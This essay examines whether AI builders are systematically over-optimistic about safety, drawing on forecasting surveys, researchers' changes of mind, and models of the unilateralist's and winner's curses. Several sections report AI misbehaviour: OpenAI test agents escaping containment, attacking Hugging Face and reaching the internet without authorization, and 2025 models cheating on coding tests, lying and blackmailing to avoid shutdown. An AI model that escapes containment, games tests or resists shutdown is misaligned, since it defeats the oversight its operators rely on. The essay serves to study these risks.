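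The dates are not very reliable either. Respondents put AI doing every task and AI doing every occupation about 70 years apart, though the two are nearly the same thing. Half of the respondents were given a probability and asked for the year, and the others were given a year and asked for the probability. In 2023, the 50 percent point for every task was 17 years away in the first group's forecast and 34 years away in the second's. Even 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, so the wording of the question does not explain the whole change.

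Forecasts for particular tasks have shifted in both directions. Researchers afterwards predicted later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey and earlier dates for three. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the forecast dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier.

The clearest error was about mathematics. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when a leading AI company would be able to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. This was one of only six tasks out of 39 to which the combined forecast gave less than a 50 percent chance within ten years. In September 2026, less than three years later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about how fluids flow. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

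One task is a small sample, and this one stands out partly because the result was so dramatic. But the experts in the forecasting tournament also overestimated how hard it would be to make AI good at mathematics. In both cases, people who knew a great deal about AI made the opposite of Simon's and Minsky's error.

Overestimating how long human-level AI will take to arrive can still make a builder too optimistic about safety, because less time remains for safety research than the builder expects. Suppose a builder in 2022 thought that the necessary research would take 30 years and that human-level AI would arrive in 2060. The builder would expect to finish eight years early, but if human-level AI arrived in 2047, the research would finish five years late. The builder would have misjudged the chance of success even if the 30-year estimate was exactly right.

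### Yudkowsky's changes of mind

Yudkowsky has changed his views on AI safety a great deal, mostly toward thinking it is harder. In the late 1990s he thought that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and do it. On that view, making AI safe needs no separate work, and the best thing a person can do is build it quickly.

By 2001, Yudkowsky had changed his mind. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he treated safety as a design problem and wrote that the future of humanity was at stake. He ruled out any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a method would fail once the AI improved. He also wanted programmers to stay "professionally paranoid" even if all the evidence so far was reassuring.

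He was still hopeful, and warned readers not to give up too early on getting everything they wanted. He argued that people recognize unfriendly behavior when they hear about it because they have a complicated sense of what is friendly. If an AI could fully understand that sense, its designers might not have to compromise at all. He hoped that a good enough design would do the friendly thing even if all of its programmers were mistaken about what that was.

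In late 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky realized that his early plans for AI would have been fatal, as he recalled in his 2008 post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. One reader of the post asked how much his "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking. In 2022, he argued in *AGI Ruin* that humanity was on course to fail.

A person who has repeatedly found a problem harder than expected can learn from those errors in two ways. They can raise their estimate of its difficulty by more than the latest evidence requires, until the next surprise is as likely to be good as bad. They can also become less sure of everything they think about the problem. Yudkowsky clearly did the first, but his critics doubt that he did the second.

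Some later evidence arguably suggests that the problem is easier than Yudkowsky came to believe. Today's language models understand what people want much better than many people expected in 2001. Yudkowsky answers that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. He may be right, but when he was younger, he considered this understanding a large part of the problem.

His story fits the claim about builders well, since he was most optimistic when he knew least. But he is only one person, and his revisions are not independent, because each started from his previous view. He also became famous for his warnings, whereas someone who looked into AI safety in 2000, decided it was easier than expected and took up another subject would have left no comparable record of their views.

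### Revisions by other researchers

Surveys give some evidence about a wider group. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about a problem described by Stuart Russell, in which an AI system pursuing its objective sacrifices anything the objective leaves out, and so gives people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Compared with other problems in AI, researchers rated this one as harder in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

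This fits the claim, but it is hard to interpret because researchers were comparing Russell's problem with other problems. Between 2016 and 2023 AI systems became good at translation, writing and many other tasks that had once seemed difficult. If the other problems became easier and Russell's stayed the same, researchers would rate his as relatively harder even if they hadn't changed their minds about it.

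Carlsmith's estimate also rose, from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent within about a year. He examined revisions of this kind in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He thought that many people accept an argument for danger in the abstract but become properly worried only when they see an impressive AI system. If they already expected such systems, seeing one should not worry them much more. Someone who can foresee being more frightened in five years, after seeing only what they now expect to see, should be more frightened today.

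A rise in an estimate from 5 to 10 percent proves nothing by itself, because a rational person who starts at 5 percent can have up to a one in two chance of reaching 10 percent at some point.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team aimed to solve within four years the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. EA Crux Project's profile *Jan Leike* attributes the deadline to Leike's belief that little time was left to solve the problem.

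OpenAI's project resembles the Dartmouth proposal, and given the planning fallacy, one would expect such a project to overrun. But people can set a deadline based on when they need an answer as well as when they expect one. OpenAI said at the time that the goal was ambitious and success was not certain.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after it was formed. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He did not say that the problem had turned out harder than he thought, and he continued working on it at Anthropic.

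The end of the team is therefore poor evidence about how difficult alignment is. It is better evidence of a mistaken estimate about OpenAI, because the plan assumed that the company would keep supporting the work for four years, until July 2027. A builder's chance of success also depends on conditions such as continued company support, which an engineer listing technical problems could easily leave out.

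### OpenAI's containment failures in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards and nobody had told them to attack the company.

OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a requirement for more evidence that a model is aligned throughout its training. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

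According to the statement, before July OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every training run or test in which models could use tools. This gap resembles a missing branch in the pruned fault tree, except that OpenAI knew about it and had judged it less important. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring, which covers the gap, uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

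A smaller incident followed on September 20, when an agent that was not supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing the August measures. OpenAI said the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls. It stopped running its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further.

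Eight days later OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working toward this goal, because AI systems develop new and complicated behavior each time they become more capable.

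Training resumed on October 1. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was running frontier training without live internet access and using its strongest models to look for weaknesses in their own containment.

In about ten weeks, OpenAI had therefore twice raised its estimate of how hard containment is. The September failure is more telling because OpenAI already knew after July that it had been overconfident and had every reason to correct this fully, but still did not correct it enough.

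This evidence has limits. In the two months between the incidents, OpenAI's staff could reasonably have become slightly more confident with each day that passed without a breach, like the builder who sees no accidents. A record made up only of public announcements would omit these small increases in confidence, because uneventful days aren't news. OpenAI also had to satisfy regulators and the public, so its statements are not a direct record of what its researchers believed. And containment is only part of safety. A perfectly aligned system would not need it, and a badly aligned one might stay contained for years.

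In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he was concerned that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. He thought AI might keep improving at its recent speed until it was driving its own development. His concern seems to come at least as much from the speed of progress as from any discovery that alignment is harder than he had thought.

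### Informed people who became more hopeful

Other well-informed people became more optimistic. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. He had also been optimistic in 2022, but early in 2025 he grew nervous enough to write a memo to colleagues at Anthropic, because new models trained with much more reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests, lying, and, in experiments, blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. By the end of that year, he thought the memo had not aged well.

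Anthropic's tests changed Leike's mind. In them, one AI system simulates a scenario that might lead the tested model to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people. Another AI system then evaluates what the model did. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Leike was most impressed by how simple the remedies were. Adding some training data aimed at the problem reduced the rate of blackmail and similar behavior almost to zero.

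Leike considered whether a model might behave well only because it had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic found a set of training data that was making one model more aware of tests, and removed that data. The finished model was both less aware of tests and better behaved, so he concluded that test awareness explained only a small part of the improvement. He added that he could not speak for other companies' models.

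Leike does not claim to know how to align superintelligence. He calls the current situation "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what today's models do. He hopes nobody will have to solve the harder problem unaided, since developers need only build an AI that they can trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are, and it can do the rest. One reader objected that human researchers catch each other's errors because they make different ones, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. Shared causes similarly disabled the five cooling systems at Browns Ferry.

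Two months before Leike's essay, his colleague Evan Hubinger drew a gloomier conclusion from much the same evidence. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a document for Anthropic's staff, and Leike was among those who commented on it. Hubinger agreed that current models are quite well aligned. He thought he would probably trust the considered values of one of Anthropic's models over those of a typical human.

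He remained very worried because he thought researchers had not yet reached the hard parts. At the start of 2024 he had listed three ways a model could end up with bad goals and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| Source of bad goals | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, on a large enough scale | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a harmful character the model learned from text | 10–15% | Researchers have met only easily detected cases |
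| Long training on tasks that reward gaining resources and influence | 20–25% | Hardly tested yet, and still the most worrying |

Hubinger's published estimates are unusually helpful because they show which part of the problem he changed his mind about. He became slightly more hopeful about the first danger after developers trained much larger models without encountering it. The change was small because he had already thought that danger unlikely. The second danger had appeared, but in models that wrote out their bad intentions in plain language, and he expects more capable models to hide them better. Companies had not yet done much of the training that would reveal the third, such as training an AI to run a business for years.

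Leike and Hubinger disagree mainly about how much we can infer about later models from success with today's. In the formula for a failed search, they disagree about d, the chance that the tests of 2025 would have revealed a serious problem if there was one. Leike thinks AI will improve gradually, so developers can adapt their methods as they go. If he is right, d is fairly high. Hubinger thinks the tests have hardly covered the third danger, and for that danger d is close to zero.

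Both men wrote before OpenAI's failures in 2026, which showed that good average behavior in tests is not enough when thousands of capable agents are at work and only a few need to misbehave. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) had similarly argued in March that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. OpenAI's failures do not refute what Leike said about Anthropic's models, because they involved another company's models, some of them with reduced safeguards.

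### Do the safety revisions run one way?

The revisions have been mixed. Yudkowsky, Carlsmith and the surveyed researchers came to see the problem as harder, as did OpenAI on containment. Leike revised his view in one direction and then the other, and Hubinger became more hopeful about one of three dangers. The martingale test therefore does not show that well-informed people, as a group, were too optimistic about safety.

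These revisions would be weak evidence even if they had all gone in the same direction. Few of these people gave probabilities, and many were watching the same models, so there are far fewer independent pieces of evidence than people. People also choose which changes of mind to publish. A dramatic change makes a better essay than a small adjustment, and employees of AI companies may find it easier to write about progress than about losing hope.

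People can change their estimate of the risk from AI without changing their view of how hard the problem is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He has written that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce it to 7 percent. Someone who agrees with him might raise their estimate after a treaty negotiation fails, without learning anything new about AI.

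If less informed builders overestimate their chances of building safe AI, people should revise their estimates toward "harder" when they first learn about the problem. After that, their estimates could move either way, so the claim doesn't require a steady drift. Yudkowsky's early reversal fits this, and so does the later disagreement between Leike and Hubinger, who had both studied alignment for years. But only Yudkowsky's case shows how someone's estimate changed when they first learned about the problem, and he is not a typical builder.

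Companies could produce much better evidence by writing down probabilities before they know the results. The safety cases that OpenAI wants would be a natural place for these estimates. Suppose a company states before each of twenty training runs that it is 95 percent sure its containment will hold. It should expect about one failure. If the estimates are right and the failures are unrelated, there would be three or more failures only about 8 percent of the time, so a company that had three would have good reason to lower its next estimate. Such a record would show whether builders are too confident about containment, and whether teams that know more about safety give better estimates than teams that know less.

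## Why the first to act tend to be the most optimistic

Even if such records showed that teams' estimates were right on average, the teams that built an AI system could still be too optimistic, because only those with the highest estimates would build, as in the earlier example of sixty teams. Whether less informed teams would do most of the building depends on how they treat their own ignorance.

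### One large error is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which several people or groups can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each decides alone. Even a harmful action will be taken if one of them overestimates its value by enough.

One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

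In the model, an act has a true value V, and not acting has a value of 0. Each of N teams estimates V with a random error, and acts if its estimate is above 0. If V is negative, a team acts only when its error is larger than −V. Let F(−V) be the probability that an error is smaller than that. Then

P(one team acts) = 1 − F(−V)

P(at least one of N teams acts) = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the true value of building an AI system now is −1. The teams' errors are independent, follow a bell curve and average zero, so no team is biased toward optimism. Well-informed teams' errors have a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of their estimates fall within 1 of the true value. Less informed teams' errors have a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how often at least one team builds.

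| Teams able to build | All well informed | All less informed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 29% | 52% |
| 5 | 58% | 84% |
| 20 | 97% | More than 99% |

Each well-informed team makes the right decision 84 percent of the time, but the chance that all five do is only 0.84⁵, or 42 percent.

The teams that build estimate the value at 0.53 on average if they are well informed and 1.28 if they are not. The true value is −1, so they overestimate it by 1.53 and 2.28 respectively. Someone who interviewed only these teams would think AI developers were badly biased, although the average estimate across all teams is exactly right.

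When any one party can block an act, a single overly pessimistic party can also prevent something worth doing. If building were worth +1 and five well-informed teams each had a veto, at least one would use it 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution.

### The winner's curse

Economists had already studied a similar problem in auctions. When several companies bid for the right to drill in the same oil field, each estimates how much oil is there, and the one with the highest estimate usually wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner pays too much. With five bidders, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the truth.

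Careful bidders protect themselves from overpaying by "bid shading". They ask what they would think the oil field was worth if they learned that everyone else had estimated less, and they bid no more than that. A winner who overpays also bears the cost and may learn from it. People learn less from the unilateralist's curse, because others bear much of the harm.

The same selection happens when a client chooses the lowest bid for a software project. Suppose a job will take 1,000 hours and five firms make unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 200 hours. The lowest estimate will average about 767 hours, so the client should expect the job to overrun by about 30 percent even though none of the firms is optimistic. Firms that make much larger errors than others will win more of the contracts and overrun by more.

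Some overruns in large IT projects may therefore come from how clients choose rather than from the planning fallacy. But selection can't explain all the optimism. The developers studied by Jørgensen and colleagues gave estimates that were far too low for a large system, even though no client had chosen among them.

### Which teams build first

In the worked example, 31 percent of the less informed teams build, compared with 16 percent of the well-informed teams. If the two groups are the same size, about two thirds of the teams that build will be less informed, even though the less informed teams' estimates are no more optimistic on average.

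Suppose, in the same model, that the value of building an AI system is negative today but rises by 0.5 a year as safety research progresses. If each team's error stays the same over time and each builds as soon as its own estimate reaches 0, the most optimistic team will build first. With five well-informed teams, the first will build on average 2.3 years before the true value reaches 0, compared with 4.7 years for five less informed teams.

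If five less informed teams and five better informed teams are waiting, the first to build will be a less informed team about 78 percent of the time. But if there is one of each, the less informed team will go first only half the time, because its larger error is as likely to make it too cautious as too hopeful. Selection is therefore weaker in an industry with a few leading companies than in one with dozens of start-ups.

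The result also depends on whether building is a mistake. If the true value of building is +1, 84 percent of well-informed teams build and 69 percent of less informed ones do. Larger errors make teams choose wrongly more often, whether the right choice is to build or not.

The model also assumes that building has the same value whoever does it. This is harder to accept for AI, because a team that understands safety would presumably build a safer system. Suppose building is worth −0.5 if a well-informed team does it and −1.5 if a less informed team does, and each team's estimate of that value is unbiased. Then 31 percent of the well-informed teams would build, compared with 23 percent of the less informed teams. The less informed builders would still overestimate the value by more, by 2.7 on average compared with 1.1.

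### Teams that allow for their ignorance

So far, every team has taken its own estimate at face value. The result reverses if teams are more careful and correct their estimates as in reference class forecasting, moving them further toward the average of similar projects when their own information is poor.

Suppose all the teams know that the values of such projects average −1, with a standard deviation of 1. This knowledge is what statisticians call a prior. If a team's errors have a standard deviation of σ, its best estimate is

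corrected estimate = −1 + (own estimate + 1) ÷ (1 + σ²)

A well-informed team moves halfway from −1 toward its own estimate, so it builds only if that estimate is above 1. A less informed team moves one fifth of the way, so it builds only if its estimate is above 4. When the true value is −1, the well-informed team builds 2.3 percent of the time and the less informed team 0.6 percent.

Less informed teams now build less often, because they know they need much stronger evidence. So larger errors alone are not enough to support the claim about AI builders. The claim also requires that less informed teams adjust too little for their ignorance.

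Less informed builders may not need to make a large mistake to overestimate their chances. Suppose a less informed team thinks its errors are as small as everyone else's. It will build whenever its estimate is above 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. That is seven times as often as a well-informed team builds when it judges its errors correctly.

Well-informed teams can be too sure as well, as the experts in McKenzie's study were. Suppose both kinds of team underestimate the size of their errors by the same proportion. Less informed teams then build more often only if teams believe their errors are less than about 71 percent of their true size. In the tests of overprecision, the ranges that people were 90 percent sure of contained the right answer less than half the time. If errors follow a bell curve, those people thought their errors were less than 41 percent of their true size. At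 41 percent, well-informed teams would build 12 percent of the time and less informed teams 20 percent.

| How teams treat their own estimates | Well-informed teams that build | Less informed teams that build |
|---|---|---|
| They take them at face value | 16% | 31% |
| They think their errors are 41% of their true size | 12% | 20% |
| They judge their errors correctly | 2.3% | 0.6% |

This supports the claim if AI builders misjudge their errors as badly as people in those tests did. But the tests asked about facts such as the length of the Nile, and a company deciding whether to risk billions of dollars may take more care.

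The prior also has to be right. If the teams wrongly believe that these projects are worth +1 on average, discounting their own evidence makes them too hopeful. When a project's true value is −1, the well-informed teams will build 50 percent of the time and the less informed teams 93 percent, because the less informed teams give less weight to the evidence that could have corrected their prior. Moore and Healy's quiz-takers made a similar error when a quiz was harder than they expected.

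### Learning from other people's restraint

A team can also learn from the fact that nobody else has acted. Petersen's essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational people would do this, and that the unilateralist's curse, as usually described, therefore applies only to people who ignore this evidence.

In another example Petersen takes from Bostrom and colleagues, several scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and each could publish the discovery. Publishing might help people defend against such a virus or help someone make a weapon. Suppose there are five scientists, publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist has a 75 percent chance of judging correctly which it is.

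A scientist who thinks publishing is good should notice that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If everyone follows their own impression, the silence of the other four means they all think publishing is bad. Her impression cancels out one of theirs and leaves three against. The chance that publishing is good is then

1 ÷ (1 + (0.75 ÷ 0.25)³) = 1 ÷ 28

or about 4 percent, so she should stay silent.

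But the others can reason in the same way. If all five would stay silent whatever they thought, she learns nothing from their silence and should go back to trusting her own impression. Petersen shows that a stable solution exists in which the scientists act partly at random. In this example, each scientist who thinks publishing is good should publish with a probability of about 43 percent. With fifteen scientists, that probability falls to about 15 percent.

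| How the five scientists decide | Harmful discovery published | Beneficial discovery not published |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 76% | 0.1% |
| Each acts partly at random, as above | 43% | 14% |
| They take a majority vote | 10% | 10% |

Rational scientists would still publish a harmful discovery about 42 percent of the time, no matter how many of them there were, whereas scientists who followed their own impressions would become almost certain to publish it as their number grew. Voting works much better because it uses everyone's information.

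Bostrom and colleagues had made much the same point and suggested this kind of reasoning as one remedy. They calculated how high an estimate people should require before acting if an act's true value is as likely to be positive as negative, and both that value and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0, but each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1. In the example with a true value of −1, if four well-informed teams followed this rule, at least one would build 9 percent of the time instead of 50.

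They doubted that people could do such calculations in practice. Petersen is more hopeful. He cites a study of federal auctions in which companies avoided the winner's curse impressively well, and another in which individuals in experimental juries took account of when their vote would matter, although the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, considered people who share the same goals but can't communicate. Each sees their own evidence, and all have the same chance of seeing any particular piece of it. He proved that if all of them follow the best rule they could share, nobody can improve the result by changing their own behavior alone, so nobody has a reason to break the rule.

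AI companies would find it hard to reason like Petersen's scientists, because they would need to know how many others could build a similar system and why they hadn't. A rival may be holding back because it thinks the system is dangerous, or because it can't afford the computing power. Companies also want to be first. In the race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), those most worried about a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry.

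### What people do in practice

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested whether people allow for the curse. In eight experiments with 1,518 participants, people had the same goal but different information, and any one of them could make a risky event happen for everyone. In some experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers or judges considered scenarios. In others, members of the public played games for money.

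Participants often acted when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, so they acted too often. But they also disliked the idea of being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes held back when acting looked worthwhile. The tendency to act too often was usually stronger. It weakened when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

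Baldava describes one of the games in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation based on it. A prize was in box A or box B with equal probability. The group opened box A unless at least one person chose box B. Each person received a private hint and knew how likely it was to be right, from 51 to 100 percent. The simulation uses rough formulas, fitted to the experimental data, to estimate how strong a hint for box B had to be before someone acted on it.

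| People in the group | Typical threshold, prize of 1 cent | Typical threshold, prize of $1 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| 40 | 77% | 81% | 96% |

By these formulas, people in groups of three were about cautious enough, or slightly too cautious when the prize was larger. People in groups of forty were hardly more cautious, although they should have acted only if they were almost certain.

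Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, and they know the stakes are high, so they may be closer to the groups of three. But people in the game had no reason to compete, since they all shared the same goal. An AI company that acts alone may earn a fortune, and it can more easily avoid feeling solely responsible by telling itself that a rival would have built the system anyway.

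Players were also told how reliable their information was. The game shows that people neglect what others might know, but the claim about less informed builders depends on people misjudging their own ignorance, which the game doesn't show.

### How founders rate their chances

Starting a company resembles building AI more than opening a box does. For *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently started, bought or otherwise acquired a business. Most had invested at least $10,000, and half worked 60 hours a week or more, so they had good reason to think hard about their prospects.

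On average, the owners gave their own business an 81 percent chance of succeeding, but gave "any business like yours" only a 59 percent chance. A third said their success was certain, and just 5 percent thought their chances were worse than those of similar businesses. Earlier studies had found that between 50 and 71 percent of businesses closed or changed hands within five years.

Cooper and colleagues expected business owners with more education, experience and money to be more optimistic, since these seemed to improve a firm's chances. But nine measures of preparation together explained only about 1 percent of the differences in how owners rated their odds. If preparation does improve a firm's chances, the least prepared owners overestimated their odds the most, because they were about as optimistic as the others. Kruger and Dunning found a similar pattern among students.

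The survey has weaknesses as evidence about who chooses to start a business. The typical owner had already been running the business for a year. People often become more enthusiastic about a choice after making it, so some owners may have been less hopeful when they decided. The survey also had no comparison group of people who had considered starting a business and decided against it.

The owners may have been less overoptimistic than the closure figures suggest, because many businesses close for reasons other than failure. Hogarth and Karelaia's *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* cites a study which found that about half of firms close within four years, but that owners consider only about two thirds of the closures unsuccessful. That implies a failure rate of about 33 percent, so an average estimate of an 81 percent chance of success would be about 14 points too high.

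### Too many entrants without overconfidence

Hogarth and Karelaia showed that selection alone can produce some of this optimism. In their model, a business succeeds if its founder's skill is above a certain level, and each potential founder estimates their own skill imperfectly but without bias. Some people who aren't skilled enough think they are, so they start businesses and fail. Others are skilled enough but think they aren't, so they never start. Researchers can count the failures but not the missed opportunities, so too many people seem to enter the market, and those who enter seem overconfident, even if potential founders are right about themselves on average. Some people without enough skill enter even if potential founders are underconfident on average.

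The founders in this model take into account how good their information is, so the model also serves as a check on the reversal in the worked example. People with poorer information about their own skill enter less often when success is rare, but more often when success is common and the cost of entry is not high. If building safe AI is like entering a market where success is rare, less informed teams that know how little they know should mostly stay out.

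In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tried to measure overconfidence directly with an experimental game. Players decided at the same time whether to enter a market that had room for only some of them. The game then ranked the entrants. Higher-ranked entrants earned more, and those near the bottom could lose money. In some rounds the ranks were random, and in others they depended on performance on a test of skill or knowledge.

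According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, the entrants together made an average of $16.87 a round when ranks were random, but lost an average of $1.56 a round when ranks depended on skill. They lost money overall in 6 percent of the random rounds and 42 percent of the skill rounds. Most players had predicted the number of entrants accurately, so they seemed to think the other entrants would lose money but they would not. Camerer and Lovallo thought players who had volunteered for a contest of skill forgot that their opponents had volunteered too, a mistake they called reference group neglect.

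Hogarth and Karelaia disagree with this reading. Players have some idea of their own rank in a skill round but none in a random round. When few players can succeed, this extra information should lead more players to enter, even if nobody is overconfident.

People who allowed properly for their errors should not lose money on average, so the loss in the skill rounds suggests some overconfidence. But the loss was small, and the profit of $16.87 in the random-rank rounds suggests that too few people entered those. Some of the gap between the two kinds of round may therefore come from people being too cautious when ranks were random.

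In a 2007 study described in *Overconfidence*, too many people entered a market when it looked easy to compete in, and too few did when it looked hard. An AI team that knows of only a few safety problems may think its task is easy, while a team that knows of many thinks it is hard. If they behave like the people in this study, the less informed team will be more likely to build. That would be a reason, separate from selection, to think less informed builders may overestimate their chances, although nobody has run the experiment with AI developers.

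### A principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in these situations follow a "principle of conformity". Anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They suggested several ways of doing this:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This may not settle the disagreement, and some information is too dangerous to share.
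- They can adjust their own estimates for the curse, as a careful bidder does in an auction.
- They can keep their own opinion but let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

The group could decide by following existing laws or by voting. Someone who can't contact the others could imagine how a vote would go and act on the result. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the curse, because one person's error is as likely to make them too cautious as too hopeful. With such a rule, a group of five well-informed teams in the worked example would build 16 percent of the time instead of 58 percent.

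Scientists have sometimes given up the freedom to act alone. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They held to this until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

Voting would greatly reduce harmful building in the worked example, but it would also block some beneficial building. The table shows how often a group of five teams would build under each rule.

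| True value of building and quality of information | Any team may build | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| −1, well-informed teams | 58% | 3% |
| −1, less informed teams | 84% | 17% |
| +1, well-informed teams | More than 99% | 97% |
| +1, less informed teams | More than 99% | 83% |

Among less informed teams, a vote prevents the harmful project in 67 cases out of 100 and blocks the beneficial one in 17 out of 100. If the harm and the benefit are equally large, voting is better unless beneficial projects are about four times as common as harmful ones, or about 18 times as common among well-informed teams. Voting therefore works less well for less informed teams, although they also do more damage without it.

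Voting also relies on the teams making different mistakes. Suppose five otherwise well-informed teams share a false belief that adds 1.5 to all their estimates. A majority will then vote for the harmful project 83 percent of the time.

The group also has to decide who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the only reason some people can't act is that they thought the idea was bad and so never developed the ability. If only those who have already begun building can vote in the worked example, every voter will have an estimate above 0, and the vote will be unanimous. A vote among the leading AI companies would have the same weakness, since it would exclude researchers who refused to work on AI systems they considered too dangerous.

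National laws cannot fully solve the problem either. If each country decides for itself, the most optimistic country will allow what the others forbid.

### When the optimist is right

Many people who acted against the majority later turned out to be right. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) admits that its principle seems to have the embarrassing implication that Galileo should have stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes around the Sun. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the other officials with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. A vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret, but a vote that included the American public might not have.

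Bostrom and colleagues offered several replies. People may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. People may also have deferred too much to authority in the past, and the curse may by chance have offset their excessive caution. Or humanity may have been lucky. If most of those dissenters were in effect making the same bet, that science and technology would turn out to be good, their many successes are closer to one winning bet than to hundreds.

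*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressure to conform is still strong. Loyalty to friends, fear of lawsuits and the punishment of dissenters all discourage people from acting alone, so a new principle of conformity could make people too cautious. At AI companies, though, social pressure doesn't always favor caution, because staff may find it harder to argue for delay than for going ahead.

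Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought institutions often keep the curse under control. A scientist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for further testing even if it might have side effects, because later tests are meant to find them. A market economy also benefits from some overoptimism, because most new businesses may be bad bets for their founders, but society gains from the few that succeed.

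In these cases, someone can stop the project after a mistake, or the people who made the mistake bear most of the losses. This may not be true of highly capable AI. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three.

If a group wrongly rejects a beneficial AI project, the team that proposed it can gather more evidence and ask again, though the delay does some harm, and could do a great deal if the system would have cured diseases. The group can't correct its mistake if it allows a project that causes a permanent catastrophe. That difference justifies more caution than the worked example suggests, since the example treats the harm and the benefit as equally large. How much more depends on the probability of catastrophe, which optimists and pessimists disagree about.

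## Whether AI companies build because they are optimistic

Several people who run AI companies have said publicly that they don't think a catastrophe is unlikely, which counts against the idea that optimism decides who builds AI. The table lists statements by leaders of the main American companies and by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who now has his own start-up, AMI Labs. The statements come from Yudkowsky and Soares's essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, from SmarterX, an AI education company, and from three articles by the news outlet Axios, *Amodei on AI* (2025), *Behind the Curtain* (2025) and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

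| Who | When | Stated view | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | Chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | If Anyone Builds It |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | If Anyone Builds It |
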